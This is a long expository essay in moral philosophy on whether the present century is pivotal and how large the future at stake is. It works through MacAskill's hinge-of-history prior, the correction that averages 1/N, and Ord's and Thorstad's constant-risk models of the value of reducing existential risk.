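# The chance of living at a pivotal time and the size of the future at stake

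## The two quantities and why they seem to conflict

Existential risk is the chance of an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts and advanced AI are among the most discussed dangers. How much good a person can do by reducing such a risk today depends on two quantities. One is the chance that the present is a decisive time, when events settle how the long-run future goes. The other is the size of that future. If both are large, little else anyone could do now matters as much. But the assumptions that make one large tend to make the other small, and philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the case for reducing existential risk.

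The usual measure of an action is its expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A rescue attempt with a 1% chance of saving a thousand people has an expected value of ten lives, the same as one that is certain to save ten. Some philosophers distrust this method when the probabilities are tiny and the possible gains are vast, but most of the dispute over pivotal times is among people who accept it.

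### Why the far future weighs so much

David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* opens with a comparison that the philosopher Derek Parfit made in 1984 between a war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the second many times worse, although the extra deaths come to only one per cent of the population. Survivors of the first war could rebuild, perhaps over centuries, and their descendants could go on for a very long time, whereas the second war would leave no descendants. The stakes in preventing a catastrophe are the difference in value between the future in which humanity averts it and the future in which humanity does not.

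The size of the stakes depends on how long humanity could last. Recorded history covers about 5,000 years. In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), the Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill compare this with three longer periods: the 200,000 or more years we have left if we last only as long as a typical mammalian species, the billion years for which the Earth may stay habitable, and the trillions of years before the last ordinary stars form. According to a summary of the paper, they conclude that any reasonable estimate of the expected future population is at least 10^24, or a trillion trillion, people. This figure is an average over many possible futures, so it can be enormous even if humanity is quite likely to end early.

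In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley add to this the moral claim that the importance of what happens does not depend on when it happens, so a life in the year 50,000 counts for as much as a life now. Together the two claims yield the longtermist premise that most of the value at stake in our choices lies in the far future. Longtermism itself is the looser view that influencing the long-term future for the better is a key moral priority of our time (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad 2025, *Essays on Longtermism*).

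A huge future gives people a reason to act only if something done now still makes a difference then. Extinction is the clearest case because it is permanent. Survival usually lasts too, since a humanity that gets through the next century has some chance of getting through many more. Someone who changes which of the two happens changes the far future, even if they can't predict anything else about it.

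Many people reject the premise or fear what it would justify. Peter Singer warned in *The Hinge of History*, published by Project Syndicate, that viewing present problems in terms of extinction can make them seem almost insignificant, and can justify almost anything that raises our odds of surviving long enough to spread beyond the Earth. The conflict between the two quantities troubles even people who accept the premise. Thorstad chose this objection partly because it doesn't require disagreeing with longtermists about ethics or expected value.

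### The claim that the present is decisive

Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". In his view, the coming centuries are the riskiest humanity will ever face and the ones that will settle the most, but wise choices would bring us through them, and our descendants could then settle the galaxy. In 1984 he had already called the next few centuries the most important in human history. In a 2015 talk, he said it now seemed fairly likely that there are no other intelligent beings in the observable universe. In that case, he said, only we could found a civilisation that fills a galaxy and lasts for billions of years, and this might be the most critical time in the history of the universe. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, notes that Parfit asserted this in print without arguing for it. The talk contains one argument, that a species confined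 to a single planet is fragile and will become less so by spreading out.

The astronomer Carl Sagan (1994) wrote in *Pale Blue Dot* that, in the long view, the few centuries around his own were special. For the first time, a species had become able to wipe itself out and to leave its planet, both through the same technology. Sagan imagined this happening on many worlds, where some civilisations put limits on what they may do and pass safely through "the time of perils", while others perish. Later writers use his phrase for the hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there.

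Sagan also estimated that a person placed on Earth at a random point in its history would have less than a one in ten million chance of landing in this critical period. (450 years is one ten-millionth of Earth's 4.5 billion years.) "Our leverage on the future is high just now," he concluded. But such a low probability is also a reason to suspect that the claim that we live in this period is mistaken.

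Sagan knew such an argument. J. Richard Gott, an astrophysicist at Princeton, had reasoned that hardly anyone lives in an extraordinary time, so we probably don't either, and our species is therefore unlikely to be very near its beginning or its end. If humans have existed for about 200,000 years and are already past the first fortieth of their span, they have at most 39 times as long left, or 7.8 million years. This is close to the upper limit of 8 million years that Sagan reports from Gott. Sagan found the argument "vaporish". He replied that we know more about ourselves than our age, including that we have just acquired the means to destroy ourselves and the means to settle elsewhere. He thought these made the near future look bleaker, and the distant future brighter, than Gott calculated. His reply is fair as far as it goes, but he admitted that he could not tell which of the two technologies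 would matter more.

People have since applied the idea to AI rather than nuclear weapons. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay built around a line from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask an alien civilisation how it survived its technological adolescence. Amodei expects AI to put humanity through a dangerous period, but he thinks our odds are good if we act carefully, and he sees a far better world afterwards. His view broadly matches the time of perils, though he doesn't estimate how low the risk would be once the danger had passed.

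### Pivotal times and influential ones

"Most important" could mean several things, and much of the recent debate depends on which meaning is used. A pivotal time is one whose events determine much of how the long-run future goes. Extinction would do this, and so would the invention of a technology that lets the people or machines of one generation make their values permanent.

Influence is a narrower notion that requires both a pivotal time and the knowledge to act on it. MacAskill defines it as the expected good that one unit of resources can do when someone spends it directly at a given time. He designed it to help decide whether someone who cares about the far future should spend money and effort now or save them for later. In his example, a hunter-gatherer had an opportunity to shape the entire future of the human race but no way of knowing it. The hunter-gatherer lived at a pivotal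 time but had little influence, because someone who can't see an opportunity can't direct resources toward it.

A person can be influential without acting. Someone who in 1910 knew what Hitler would go on to do, and had the chance to talk him out of politics, counts as highly influential even if they let the chance pass. A time also isn't highly influential just because a lot happens in it. In an earlier post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill observed that the twentieth century may have been a bigger deal than the seventeenth and still have given any single altruist less opportunity to shape events, because the seventeenth century had only a fifth as many people to share that influence.

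The word "directly" excludes investment from the comparison. At a real return of 5 per cent a year, money grows about 17,000-fold in two centuries, so if investment returns counted as influence, earlier people would nearly always have more of it. Excluding returns lets us ask whether a dollar does more good if we spend it or if a successor does. If we have a 60 per cent chance of choosing the right use for it and they will have an 80 per cent chance, then, other things being equal, we should pass it on, even if our own time is full of momentous events.

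The hinge of history hypothesis is the claim that we live at the most influential time, or one of the most influential times, there will ever be. The version MacAskill tests adds the condition that an astronomical number of people will in fact live. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that this condition doesn't fit Parfit's idea of the hinge as a time when survival is in doubt. If we knew that an astronomical number of people were going to live, we would know that humanity was not about to die out, and preventing extinction this century would not be urgent. Mogensen considers requiring instead that the *expected* number of people be astronomical, which is compatible with a serious chance that we are among the last. But MacAskill has a reason for using the stronger version. People who believe in the time of perils generally think that humanity has a decent chance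 of getting through it to a vast future, so they are committed to giving his version a decent chance of being true.

### How surprising it would be

Our prior that we live at a pivotal time is the probability we should give that claim before considering specific evidence, such as evidence about weapons or AI. MacAskill takes his prior from the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the rule that one should reason as if one were a random member of one's reference class. A reference class is the group of observers with whom one compares oneself.

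For example, about 5.4 million people live in Scotland. A resident who knows nothing yet about how funny they are should put the chance of being among the 100 funniest at 100 in 5.4 million, or one in 54,000. In general, if *m* of the *n* people in the reference class have some property, the prior probability that you have it is *m*/*n*. Evidence can raise that probability, but a few friends laughing at your jokes won't raise it far. If trillions upon trillions of people are going to live, the same rule makes it extremely improbable that we are among the million most influential.

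The self-indication assumption (SIA) is a separate rule, on which one's existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist.

### The conflict

If existential risk is high in every century and never falls, few centuries are likely to follow this one, so it would be no great coincidence if ours decided whether humanity survived. But surviving this century would also be worth less. At a risk of one in five per century, humanity has only about one chance in nine of lasting another ten centuries, and people who prevent a catastrophe in this century mostly leave their descendants to face the same risk in the next. MacAskill accepts that if risk stays high indefinitely, we should not expect a very long future and we lose the grounds for attaching enormous value to preventing extinction. Thorstad presses this point against writers who combine alarming estimates of risk, such as Toby Ord's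 one in six by 2100, with the view that reducing it is astronomically valuable. He argues that the first belief can undermine the second, although it naturally seems to support it.

Now suppose the future is vast and safe. An enormous amount of value lies ahead, but this century is one of perhaps millions, so by SSA it is very unlikely to be the decisive one. If this century is also safe, there is little danger to remove.

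The time of perils view allows for both danger now and a long future. But it places us at an exceptional moment, between an age when humanity could not destroy itself and an age when it no longer will, and that sort of claim has a low prior under SSA.

A high risk this century doesn't imply that the stakes are low, because the stakes depend on the future that would follow if humanity averted the catastrophe. Suppose an asteroid is on course to kill everyone in ten years. The actual future may be only ten years long, but if deflecting the asteroid would allow a billion safe years, the stakes are immense. If a second asteroid, which nobody could stop, were due a decade after the first, deflecting the first would gain only ten years. The immediate danger is the same in both cases, but the future that would follow it is different. In the last volume of *On What Matters*, Parfit (2017) thought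 it mattered greatly whether we have successors during the billions of years in which that "would be possible", and this conditional is the right one for measuring stakes.

So any estimate of the expected value of reducing existential risk today, and the risk from AI in particular, has to account for the current danger, the prospects of the people who survive it, and how improbable it is that so much depends on our own time.

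## Averaging over futures of unknown length

We can work out the prior for being among the funniest people in Scotland because we know how many people live there, but nobody knows how many centuries humanity has left. We can call that number N, counting the present century, so N is 1 if humanity dies out before the century ends. If we knew that N was a million, SSA would put the prior probability that ours is the most influential of the remaining centuries at one in a million. Since N is uncertain, we have to average over its possible values, and one natural way of doing this is badly wrong.

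### The estimate of one in a million

MacAskill made his first estimate in 2019, in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* He put the end of time roughly a trillion years away, when the last ordinary stars will form, and supposed that civilisation has a 0.01% chance of lasting that long. A trillion years is ten billion centuries, and 0.01% of that is a million, so the expected number of centuries is at least a million. He therefore took the natural prior for ours being the most influential to be 1 in a million. He thought this was too low in one respect, because the last centuries have hardly any future left to influence. But even if the most influential century must fall in the first tenth of history, the prior is still only 1 in 100,000. He called the argument very rough and asked for further discussion.

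The choice of prior greatly affects how much evidence the claim needs. Raising its probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 takes evidence about 10,000 times more likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false, and MacAskill doubted that informal arguments about AI or engineered pathogens were nearly that strong. With a prior of 1 in 20, ordinary evidence would be enough to reach 1 in 10.

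The simpler of William Kiely's two objections in the comments on the post is that the most influential century still to come has to arrive before civilisation ends. If this century is the last, it is the most influential one left by default. So the prior can't be lower than the chance that humanity dies out this century, which Kiely thought was well above 1 in 100,000. Toby Ord pointed out in the same discussion that a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years is compatible with a 50% chance of extinction in the next century, so MacAskill's assumption about the very long run doesn't determine the near-term risk of extinction.

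Kiely also objects that the probabilities for all the centuries that might happen don't sum to 1. They must, because exactly one of the centuries ahead will be the most influential (ignoring ties). MacAskill's model allows for ten billion centuries. He hadn't said what prior the two-billionth should get, but if it is also 1 in a million, as is every other century's, the total is 10,000.

### Averaging 1/N instead

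Kiely proposed calculating the prior for each possible length of the future, then averaging the results, weighted by each length's probability. Mogensen, who credits Kiely with similar points, showed that this rule follows from SSA. The derivation is about people, but the same reasoning applies to centuries.

Let F be the claim that this century is the most influential of those remaining. Suppose first that we know the future will last exactly *n* centuries. By SSA we are equally likely to be in any of them, and only one is the most influential, so

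Pr(F | N = *n*) = 1/*n*

In fact we don't know *n*. So we multiply the answer for each possible length by the probability of that length, and add up the products:

Pr(F) = Σ Pr(F | N = *n*) × Pr(N = *n*) = Σ (1/*n*) × Pr(N = *n*)

The last expression is the average, or expectation, of 1/N, written E(1/N). MacAskill instead divided 1 by the expectation of N, written E(N). The two methods agree only if we know exactly how long the future will be. Otherwise E(1/N) is larger than 1/E(N), and it can be larger by a huge factor, because short futures largely determine E(1/N) while long ones largely determine E(N).

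Suppose there is a 10% chance that this century is the last and a 90% chance that humanity lasts a million centuries. The expected length of the future is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1,000,000, or about 900,000 centuries, so MacAskill's method gives a prior of about 1 in 900,000. The correct calculation averages the prior over the two cases, 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/1,000,000, which is just over 10%. Almost all of that comes from the case in which there are no later centuries.

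This also makes the priors add up to 1. A later century can be the most influential only if humanity lasts long enough to reach it, so each of the other 999,999 centuries gets a prior of 0.9 in a million. Together they come to just under 90%, and our own century's 10% makes up the rest.

The table compares the two methods under each of four assumptions about the future. The second and third are examples that Kiely worked out, and the fourth fills a gap in MacAskill's original model.

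| Assumption about the future | Expected centuries | 1/E(N) | E(1/N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of 1 century, otherwise 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 0.0001% | 10% |
| 10% chance of 1 century, otherwise 1,000 | 900 | 0.11% | 10.09% |
| 1% risk of extinction in each century, up to 1,000 centuries | 100 | 1% | 4.65% |
| 0.01% chance of ten billion centuries, otherwise 1,000 | 1,001,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

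In his model, MacAskill gave one very long future a probability of 0.01% but didn't specify how long humanity lasts in the other 99.99% of cases. That length hardly affects the expected length, nearly all of which comes from the very long future, but it almost entirely determines the prior. If humanity otherwise lasts a thousand centuries, as in the last row, the prior is 1 in 1,000. If it otherwise lasts ten centuries, the prior is 1 in 10, and the expected length is still about a million centuries.

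Gott's argument about the lifespan of our species gives an even more lopsided case. It implies a one in two chance that humanity's total span will be more than twice its present age, a one in ten chance that it will be more than ten times its present age, and so on. Ord pointed out that the expected number of people is then infinite, even though any particular vast future is very improbable, because each tenfold increase in size adds the same amount to the expectation. MacAskill's first method would therefore give a prior of zero. If humanity is already 2,000 centuries old, averaging 1/N gives about a 1 in 4,000 chance that this is the most influential century of all, past ones included.

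MacAskill accepts SIA, but it does not rescue the first method. SIA gives each possible future extra weight in proportion to the number of centuries in it (assuming the same population in each). With this weighting alone, the average of 1/N becomes exactly 1/E(N). In the example with a million centuries, the weight of the long future would rise a millionfold, and the prior would fall back to 1 in 900,000. But we also know that we are in the first of the remaining centuries, and every possible future has just one first century, whatever its length. Taking this into account cancels the extra weight. If 10% is our considered probability that *this* century is the last, then even a believer in SIA should give a prior of about 10%.

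Counting people gives different figures. Mogensen supposes a 10% chance that the present generation, of 7.7 billion people, is the last. If it is, a random member has a 1 in 7,700 chance of being among the million most influential people alive now or still to come. Multiplying by 10% gives a prior of at least 1 in 77,000. This is much lower than 10%, since most people alive at a decisive time have little say in what happens. But it is thirteen orders of magnitude higher than MacAskill's prior of one in a million trillion, which assumes a population of a trillion trillion.

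Mogensen also considers whether comparing ourselves with everyone born so far could restore a low prior. At least 100 billion people have been born, so the prior for being among the million most influential of them is at most 1 in 100,000. But we can't pass resources to the dead, so whether to spend or save depends on how we compare with people who are alive now or will live later. And MacAskill himself argues that we are more influential than earlier generations, so he already accepts a claim with a similarly low prior.

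### Requiring the future to be vast

MacAskill conceded the mathematical point to Kiely, saying he had "messed up this bit" and should have used the harmonic mean of the possible populations. The harmonic mean is 1 divided by the average of 1/N. In the example with a million centuries, the harmonic mean is about ten centuries, while the ordinary mean is 900,000.

But he didn't think the correction helped people who believe we live at the hinge of history. The corrected prior is high because we might be the most influential people in a small population, which is much less important than being the most influential in a large one. Longtermists care about the worlds with a large future, so he proposed assuming such a future and applying the prior within it.

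In the example, the chance that the future is vast *and* our century is the most influential is 0.9 × 1/1,000,000, or about 1 in 1.1 million. Averaging correctly does not raise this chance. (It also means that if we learned that ours was the most influential century, we should be almost certain it was the last, which is related to a doomsday argument of Mogensen's.) The chance is even lower in MacAskill's original model. A 0.01% chance of ten billion centuries, multiplied by a 1 in ten billion chance of being in the most influential one, is 1 in 100 trillion. So his figure of 1 in a million was too low for the claim that this is the most influential century remaining, and a hundred million times too high for the joint claim, which he says he had in mind.

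In March 2020, MacAskill added a correction to the post that makes the prior of 1/*n* conditional on civilisation lasting *n* centuries. It also directs the argument against the combined claim that this is the most influential century and that an enormous future lies ahead. The later chapter includes the same condition in the hypothesis itself, but considers people rather than centuries. MacAskill imagines that humanity settles 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way, which would mean a trillion trillion people to come. The prior for being among the million most influential people is then about the chance of dealing a royal flush three times in a row. With only a hundred trillion people to come, it is one in a hundred million, comparable to winning a lottery.

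The restated hypothesis is still a fair test of Parfit's view, which MacAskill thinks probably committed Parfit to giving it a probability of more than 10%. In the example, someone with Parfit's views would put its probability near 90%, while under SSA it would be near one in a million. The difference comes from assumptions about what a long future would be like, especially whether its first century would be the pivotal one, and not from how to average.

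The restated hypothesis works much less well as a guide to action. Mogensen objects that anyone who knew it to be true would have no reason to worry about extinction this century. This objection applies to MacAskill's advice to consider only the vast futures. In the example, humanity has a million centuries ahead of it only if the 10% risk does not come to pass, so anyone who considers only those futures has already assumed that humanity survives the risk.

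Mogensen's repair requires only that the *expected* population be astronomical, which restores the urgency. But the actual population may still be small, so SSA no longer makes it extremely unlikely a priori that we are among the most influential people still to come.

### Short futures that could have been long

Kiely questioned the assumption that worlds with few people don't matter for our decisions. People may soon face a challenge, such as handing control to a benevolent AI, where success more or less guarantees billions of years of flourishing and failure leads to extinction fairly soon. If they decide to save their money for later generations and then fail, the population of their world turns out to be small. But their choice was about as important as a choice can be, because they could have made that population enormous.

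The actual size of the future can therefore differ from the size at stake, as it did in the asteroid example. If catastrophe strikes this century in our example, the actual future is one century long, but another 999,999 centuries were at stake. Removing the whole 10% risk beforehand would add 0.1 × 999,999, or nearly 100,000, centuries to the expected future. If we look only at worlds where the future is vast, the same action seems to achieve nothing, because humanity was going to survive in those worlds anyway and we have excluded the cases in which the action was needed.

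MacAskill is right about some short futures. If humanity is about to die out and nobody can prevent it, ours may well be the most influential century left, but only because there are no others to compare it with. A commenter called Kit made this point against Kiely's method. The probability of coming first in a ranking is a poor guide to how much good we can do, since in a short, hopeless future that probability is high but we can do very little good. This is a reason to ask how much we could change, but not to ignore every world that ends early, since some of them end early because people who could have changed the outcome did not.

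Nor does SSA's low prior carry over from the actual size to the size at stake. SSA compares us with people who live at some time or other. If humanity dies out this century, the trillions who might have followed never exist, and we aren't a tiny minority of anything. The low prior applies only if they do come to exist, and we have to decide what to do about the risk before we find out. A very low probability for MacAskill's combined claim is therefore not an equally low probability that a vast future depends on what we do. (How far a low prior offsets large stakes is a further matter, which requires multiplying the two.)

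A sceptic can still question the 10%, which doesn't come from SSA. The example assumes that the one dangerous century out of a million is ours. If we had no idea when the danger would come, and spread a single 10% risk evenly over a million centuries, the chance of it ending humanity in our century would be 1 in ten million. Averaging 1/N correctly keeps us from contradicting our own estimate of the risk, but it doesn't show whether the estimate is any good.

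Ord thought that this kind of suspicion proves too much, because it would imply that extinction in the next century is almost impossible, even after we had looked at the evidence. This seems to me a fair criticism of using the prior alone, since nobody should judge how dangerous a pathogen is from the number of people who might live in the year one million.

 The evidence for the 10% has to come from the dangers themselves.

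If the estimate holds up, a serious risk now is compatible with a vast expected future. In our example, humanity would last a million centuries without the danger. A one-off risk of 10% reduces the expected future by only a tenth, to about 900,000 centuries, and even a one-off risk of 90% would leave an expected 100,000. These results depend on the assumption that the danger never returns. If the same 10% risk recurred every century, the expected future would be just ten centuries long.

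## When risk is the same in every century

The simplest case to calculate is a risk that stays the same every century. The chance that the present is decisive and the size of the future at stake then cancel exactly. In *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction*, Ord (2014) concluded from such a model that the value of reducing existential risk is large but not overwhelming, and asked what additions to the model would make it vast. Sittler (2018), whom later writers cite as Thomas Adamczewski, worked through the model and several variants in *The expected value of the long-term future*. Thorstad then built the argument of *High risk, low reward* on this model.

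### Why the two effects cancel

Ord assumes that every century humanity survives has the same value, v, and that every century has the same probability, r, of existential catastrophe, given survival until then. He also assumes that every existential catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value comes afterwards.

A century counts only if humanity reaches the end of it. The chance of getting through the first century is 1 − r, the chance of getting through the first two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

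V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

The sum is finite even though it has infinitely many terms, because each term is smaller than the last by the same factor. At a risk of 20% per century the future is worth 4v, or four centuries like ours. At 0.1% it is worth 999v. (A recurring 10% risk gives nine centuries here rather than the ten mentioned earlier, because that count included the century in which the catastrophe happens. The choice makes no difference to the value of reducing risk.)

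Much of this value comes from the near future. Sittler calculates that at a risk of 1% per century, humanity can expect 99 more centuries, and half of that total comes from the first 69. In MacAskill's example, by contrast, nearly all of the expected length comes from a 0.01% chance of an immense future.

Now suppose that people remove a fraction f of this century's risk and leave the risk in later centuries as it was. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. If humanity does survive, it gains this century, worth v, and then faces the same prospects as before, worth v(1 − r)/r. Those add up to v/r, which is what a catastrophe now would destroy. The value of the action is

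fr × v/r = fv

and r has dropped out. The table shows what happens when people halve this century's risk.

| Risk per century | Future lost if catastrophe strikes now | Percentage points removed by halving the risk | Value of halving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5v | 10 | 0.5v |
| 2% | 50v | 1 | 0.5v |
| 0.1% | 1,000v | 0.05 | 0.5v |

When risk is the same in every century, the chance of living at a pivotal time and the size of the future at stake offset each other exactly. The chance that this century is the last is r, and the future that would then be lost is worth v/r, so their product is v whatever the risk. Even eliminating this century's risk adds only v. Sittler quotes Ord's comment that there is "no sweet spot" between a high risk with little future to save and a low risk with little danger to remove.

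An extra century of civilisation is still a great deal, and would seem too little only to someone who expected the value to be astronomical. Ord points out that halving the risk might mean giving up new technologies or living under much heavier surveillance, and that an expected gain of half a century is roughly in proportion to such sacrifices.

That expectation often comes from a cruder formula, which Ord calls the trivial model. It sets the value of the future at (1 − R)A, where A is the value of humanity reaching its full potential and R is the total risk, over all time, of failing to. If A is immense, even a tiny reduction in R seems to outweigh everything else. But it is easy to mistake R for this century's risk. If humanity needs 100 centuries to reach its potential and faces a 20% risk in each, its chance of success is about 1 in 5 billion. Removing all of this century's risk raises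 that only to about 1 in 4 billion. Someone who took 20% to be the total risk would value the same action at 0.2A, about four billion times too much.

### Fractions and percentage points

Halving a 20% risk removes ten times as many percentage points as halving a 2% risk and may be much harder, so comparing equal fractions may seem unfair. If people instead reduce the risk by an absolute amount δ, the gain is δ × v/r. Removing one percentage point is then worth 0.05v when the risk is 20% and 0.5v when it is 2%, so on this measure the work is less valuable when the risk is high. The gain is still at most v, because δ cannot exceed r.

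Which comparison is more useful depends on how much risk a given amount of effort removes. Ord expects each remaining percentage point to become harder to remove as the risk shrinks, and Sittler uses fractions for that reason. But if a risk is high mainly because everyone has neglected it, the first million dollars might remove a larger fraction of it than of a small, well-managed risk. The pessimist would then have the better investment even in Ord's model. The algebra takes f and δ as inputs, so it can't settle which case holds.

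### Centuries that grow in value

A constant v is hard to believe. Later centuries might have many more people, with longer and better lives. In the simplest alternative that *High risk, low reward* considers, value grows linearly, so that the second century is worth 2v, the third 3v and so on. A catastrophe now would then destroy a future worth v/r², and removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth

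fr × v/r² = fv/r

This is 5fv when the risk per century is 20% and 1,000fv when it is 0.1%. The risk no longer cancels out, because later centuries are now more valuable and a high risk makes humanity unlikely to reach them.

Faster growth makes the difference larger. If the nth century is worth n²v, the same cut is worth fv(2 − r)/r². Thorstad also considers value that grows with the cube of time, which might happen if humanity settled space in all directions at a steady speed, since a sphere's volume grows with the cube of its radius. The table shows the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk.

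| Growth in the value of a century | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% | r = 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v | 500v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v | 5 million v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v | 75 billion v |

Thorstad concludes that growth can't reconcile a high risk with an astronomical value. At a risk of 20%, the first three rows support this conclusion, and arguably the fourth does too. It is much less convincing at 2%. A 2% chance of extinction in every century is hardly an optimistic assumption, yet with cubic growth the cut in risk is worth more than seven million years of civilisation at its present size. Thorstad has reasons to doubt cubic growth: demographers expect the population to shrink, and a spacefaring civilisation would have to start expanding soon and keep expanding in every direction for many centuries.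 But someone who thinks such an expansion likely can accept the 2% risk and still conclude that the cut is enormously valuable.

Even at a risk of 20% per century, the expected value of the future is infinite if exponential growth continues forever at only 25% per century, or about 0.2% a year. Growth at that rate makes up for the falling chance of survival. Thorstad rightly dismisses endless growth. At 2.1% a year, income per person would pass 10^100 dollars within 110 centuries, and in any case a person who is a million times richer than another isn't a million times better off.

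Growth for a limited time can have a modest effect or a huge one. Sittler imagines 15 centuries with a 10% risk in each and a population growing by 11% per century, so that growth and risk offset each other. The population ends up about five times as large, which the Earth might support. Halving this century's risk then gains a little over 0.8 of a century at the present population. (Sittler's figure is about eight centuries, but that calculation leaves out the 10% risk by which the gain has to be multiplied.)

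A larger expansion can make reducing risk now worth much more. Suppose that after T centuries civilisation becomes K times as valuable per century and stays so. Those later centuries add fKv(1 − r)^T to the value of reducing risk now. If K is a million and the expansion takes ten centuries, removing a tenth of a 20% risk is worth more than 10,000v. If the expansion takes fifty centuries, the same action is worth about 1.5v. So the value of reducing risk stays near or below the limit of one century's value in Ord's model only if future centuries are worth about as much as ours, or if the much more valuable ones are a long way off.

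In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Muñoz Morán finds a similar contrast. Muñoz Morán considers an action that removes 0.01% of a single year's risk, when risk stays at about 20% per century. The action is worth about 53 minutes of the present world if the value of a year never changes, but 36 years if value rises steeply towards a very high ceiling.

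### Protection that lasts

The action considered so far affects only this century's risk, but Ord thinks some measures could also reduce risk in later centuries. Arms control methods developed for nuclear weapons might work for later weapons, and a stable institution for handling new dangers could be useful for as long as it lasted. In Ord's model, removing all risk for the next n centuries is worth nv, so ten centuries of perfect safety would add ten centuries to the expected future.

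A permanent reduction is worth more. If people cut the risk by a fraction f in every century from now on, they gain

(v/r) × f/(1 − f)

If the risk is 20% per century, permanently cutting it by a tenth is worth only five-ninths of v, and even cutting it by nine-tenths is worth only 45v. If the risk is 0.1% per century, the same cuts are worth about 111v and 9,000v. The value grows without limit as f, the fraction of risk removed, approaches 1, but Thorstad knows of no proposal that would permanently eliminate existential risk.

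This result, which again seems to count against the pessimist, looks different if one compares actions by the level of risk they reach. Harris observes in *Summary*, an outline of Thorstad's paper, that permanently reducing risk to a particular level is worth about the same whatever the starting level. Getting to 0.1% from 20% gains 995v, and getting there from 2% gains 950v. The reduction is worth no less to the pessimist, who starts at 20%, but it requires removing 99.5% of the risk instead of 95%.

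Each further century of protection is also worth less than the one before, because humanity is less likely to survive to benefit from it. Assuming constant value, Muñoz Morán calculates that removing 0.01% of the risk is worth less than two days of the present world if the effect lasts 50 years, 11 days if it lasts 500, and 16 days if it lasts 2,000. A permanent effect would be worth only a few hours more. Muñoz Morán doubts that many actions have effects lasting beyond 50 years, partly because politics and technology change and partly because someone else would probably have done something similar later.

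### What follows for pessimists

Thorstad bases on these results his claim that a high estimate of existential risk undermines the belief that reducing it has astronomical value. In Ord's model a high estimate doesn't support that belief, and in most of the variants it counts against it. When value grows linearly, removing a given fraction of the risk is a hundred times less valuable if the risk per century is 20% than if it is 0.2%. In a blog post on *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad writes that many people in this debate may have been arguing their opponents' case.

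A constant risk also works like a discount rate. A 20% risk per century reduces the expected value of a future benefit by about 0.2% for each year of delay. A benefit due in 5,000 years counts for about one seventy-thousandth of its full value, because that is the chance that anyone will be alive to enjoy it. This differs from counting benefits for less simply because they come later, which economists often do and many philosophers think unjustifiable.

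The argument depends on treating two beliefs about risk as one. Let r₁ be the risk this century and r the risk in each later century. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk, with v constant, is then worth

f × r₁ × v/r

A higher risk now makes the action *more* valuable, and a higher risk later makes it less valuable. They cancel in Ord's model only because the two risks are equal by assumption. Evidence that a particular weapon could kill everyone in the next thirty years bears directly on r₁, and may show very little about the year 3000. Thorstad replies that pessimists fear powerful new technology, and later technology will probably be more powerful still. This puts a fair demand on the pessimist, who needs some reason to expect the danger to pass. (Thorstad finds the usual reasons weak.)

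A pessimist who puts today's risk at 20% per century can hardly think it has always been that high. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, and at 20% per century the chance of surviving them all would have been less than 1 in 10^193. At 0.1% it would have been about one in seven, so our survival so far is hardly evidence against a risk of that size. The pessimist must therefore think that risk has risen steeply. In the model, it then stays at the new level forever.

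Sittler describes one future in which risk would fall and another in which it might not. If a few causes, such as great-power war and pandemics, account for most of the danger, a civilisation that survived another thousand centuries would almost certainly have dealt with them, so its risk would be lower than ours. But technological discovery might be like drawing balls from a bottomless urn, an image Sittler takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Most of the balls are harmless, a few would destroy whoever drew them, and surviving one draw doesn't make the next any safer. Constant risk makes sense in this second case, provided that people never run out of things to discover and never learn to identify dangerous discoveries before making them.

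The model also leaves out good and bad outcomes other than extinction. A permanent tyranny, for example, would be an existential catastrophe even though people went on living. Sittler notes that lasting improvements in the quality of the future might compete with preventing extinction, and the formulas support this. Making every future century 10% better would be worth 0.4v at a risk of 20% per century, four times as much as removing a tenth of this century's risk. At a risk of 0.1%, it would be worth almost a thousand times as much as that reduction. This comparison favors such improvements because it assumes that they last forever. If future lives were bad on the whole, v would be negative and preventing extinction would do harm.

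### Reasoning from the risk or from the future

The model connects the risk per century with the length of the future, so one can start from either. MacAskill's original estimate gave civilisation a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years, or ten billion centuries. If the risk is the same in all of them, it must satisfy

(1 − r)^10,000,000,000 = 0.0001

which gives an r of about 0.00000009% per century, or roughly one in a billion. On this reasoning there is almost nothing to fear from nuclear war, engineered pathogens or AI in the next hundred years. Allowing a few exceptions doesn't help much. Even if only one century in a million were dangerous and the rest were perfectly safe, the risk in each dangerous one could average no more than about 0.09%.

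The reasoning can also start from an estimate of the risk. Suppose that nuclear weapons and all other threats combined pose a risk of 0.1% per century, which many people would think too low. If the risk stays there, humanity can expect to last about a thousand more centuries, and its chance of lasting a trillion years is a decimal with more than four million zeros before the first nonzero digit. This argument uses the same equation as the previous one but reaches the opposite conclusion about whether this century is dangerous.

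If risk is constant, we should infer the length of the future from the present risk. People can count warheads, study near misses and find out what a laboratory can make. That evidence is poor, but there is no comparable evidence about the state of civilisation in a trillion years. *The discount rate is not zero* takes this approach, using the persistence of present threats and the growing ease of creating new ones to arrive at an expected 8,200 more years of human existence, which corresponds to a risk of about 1.2% per century.

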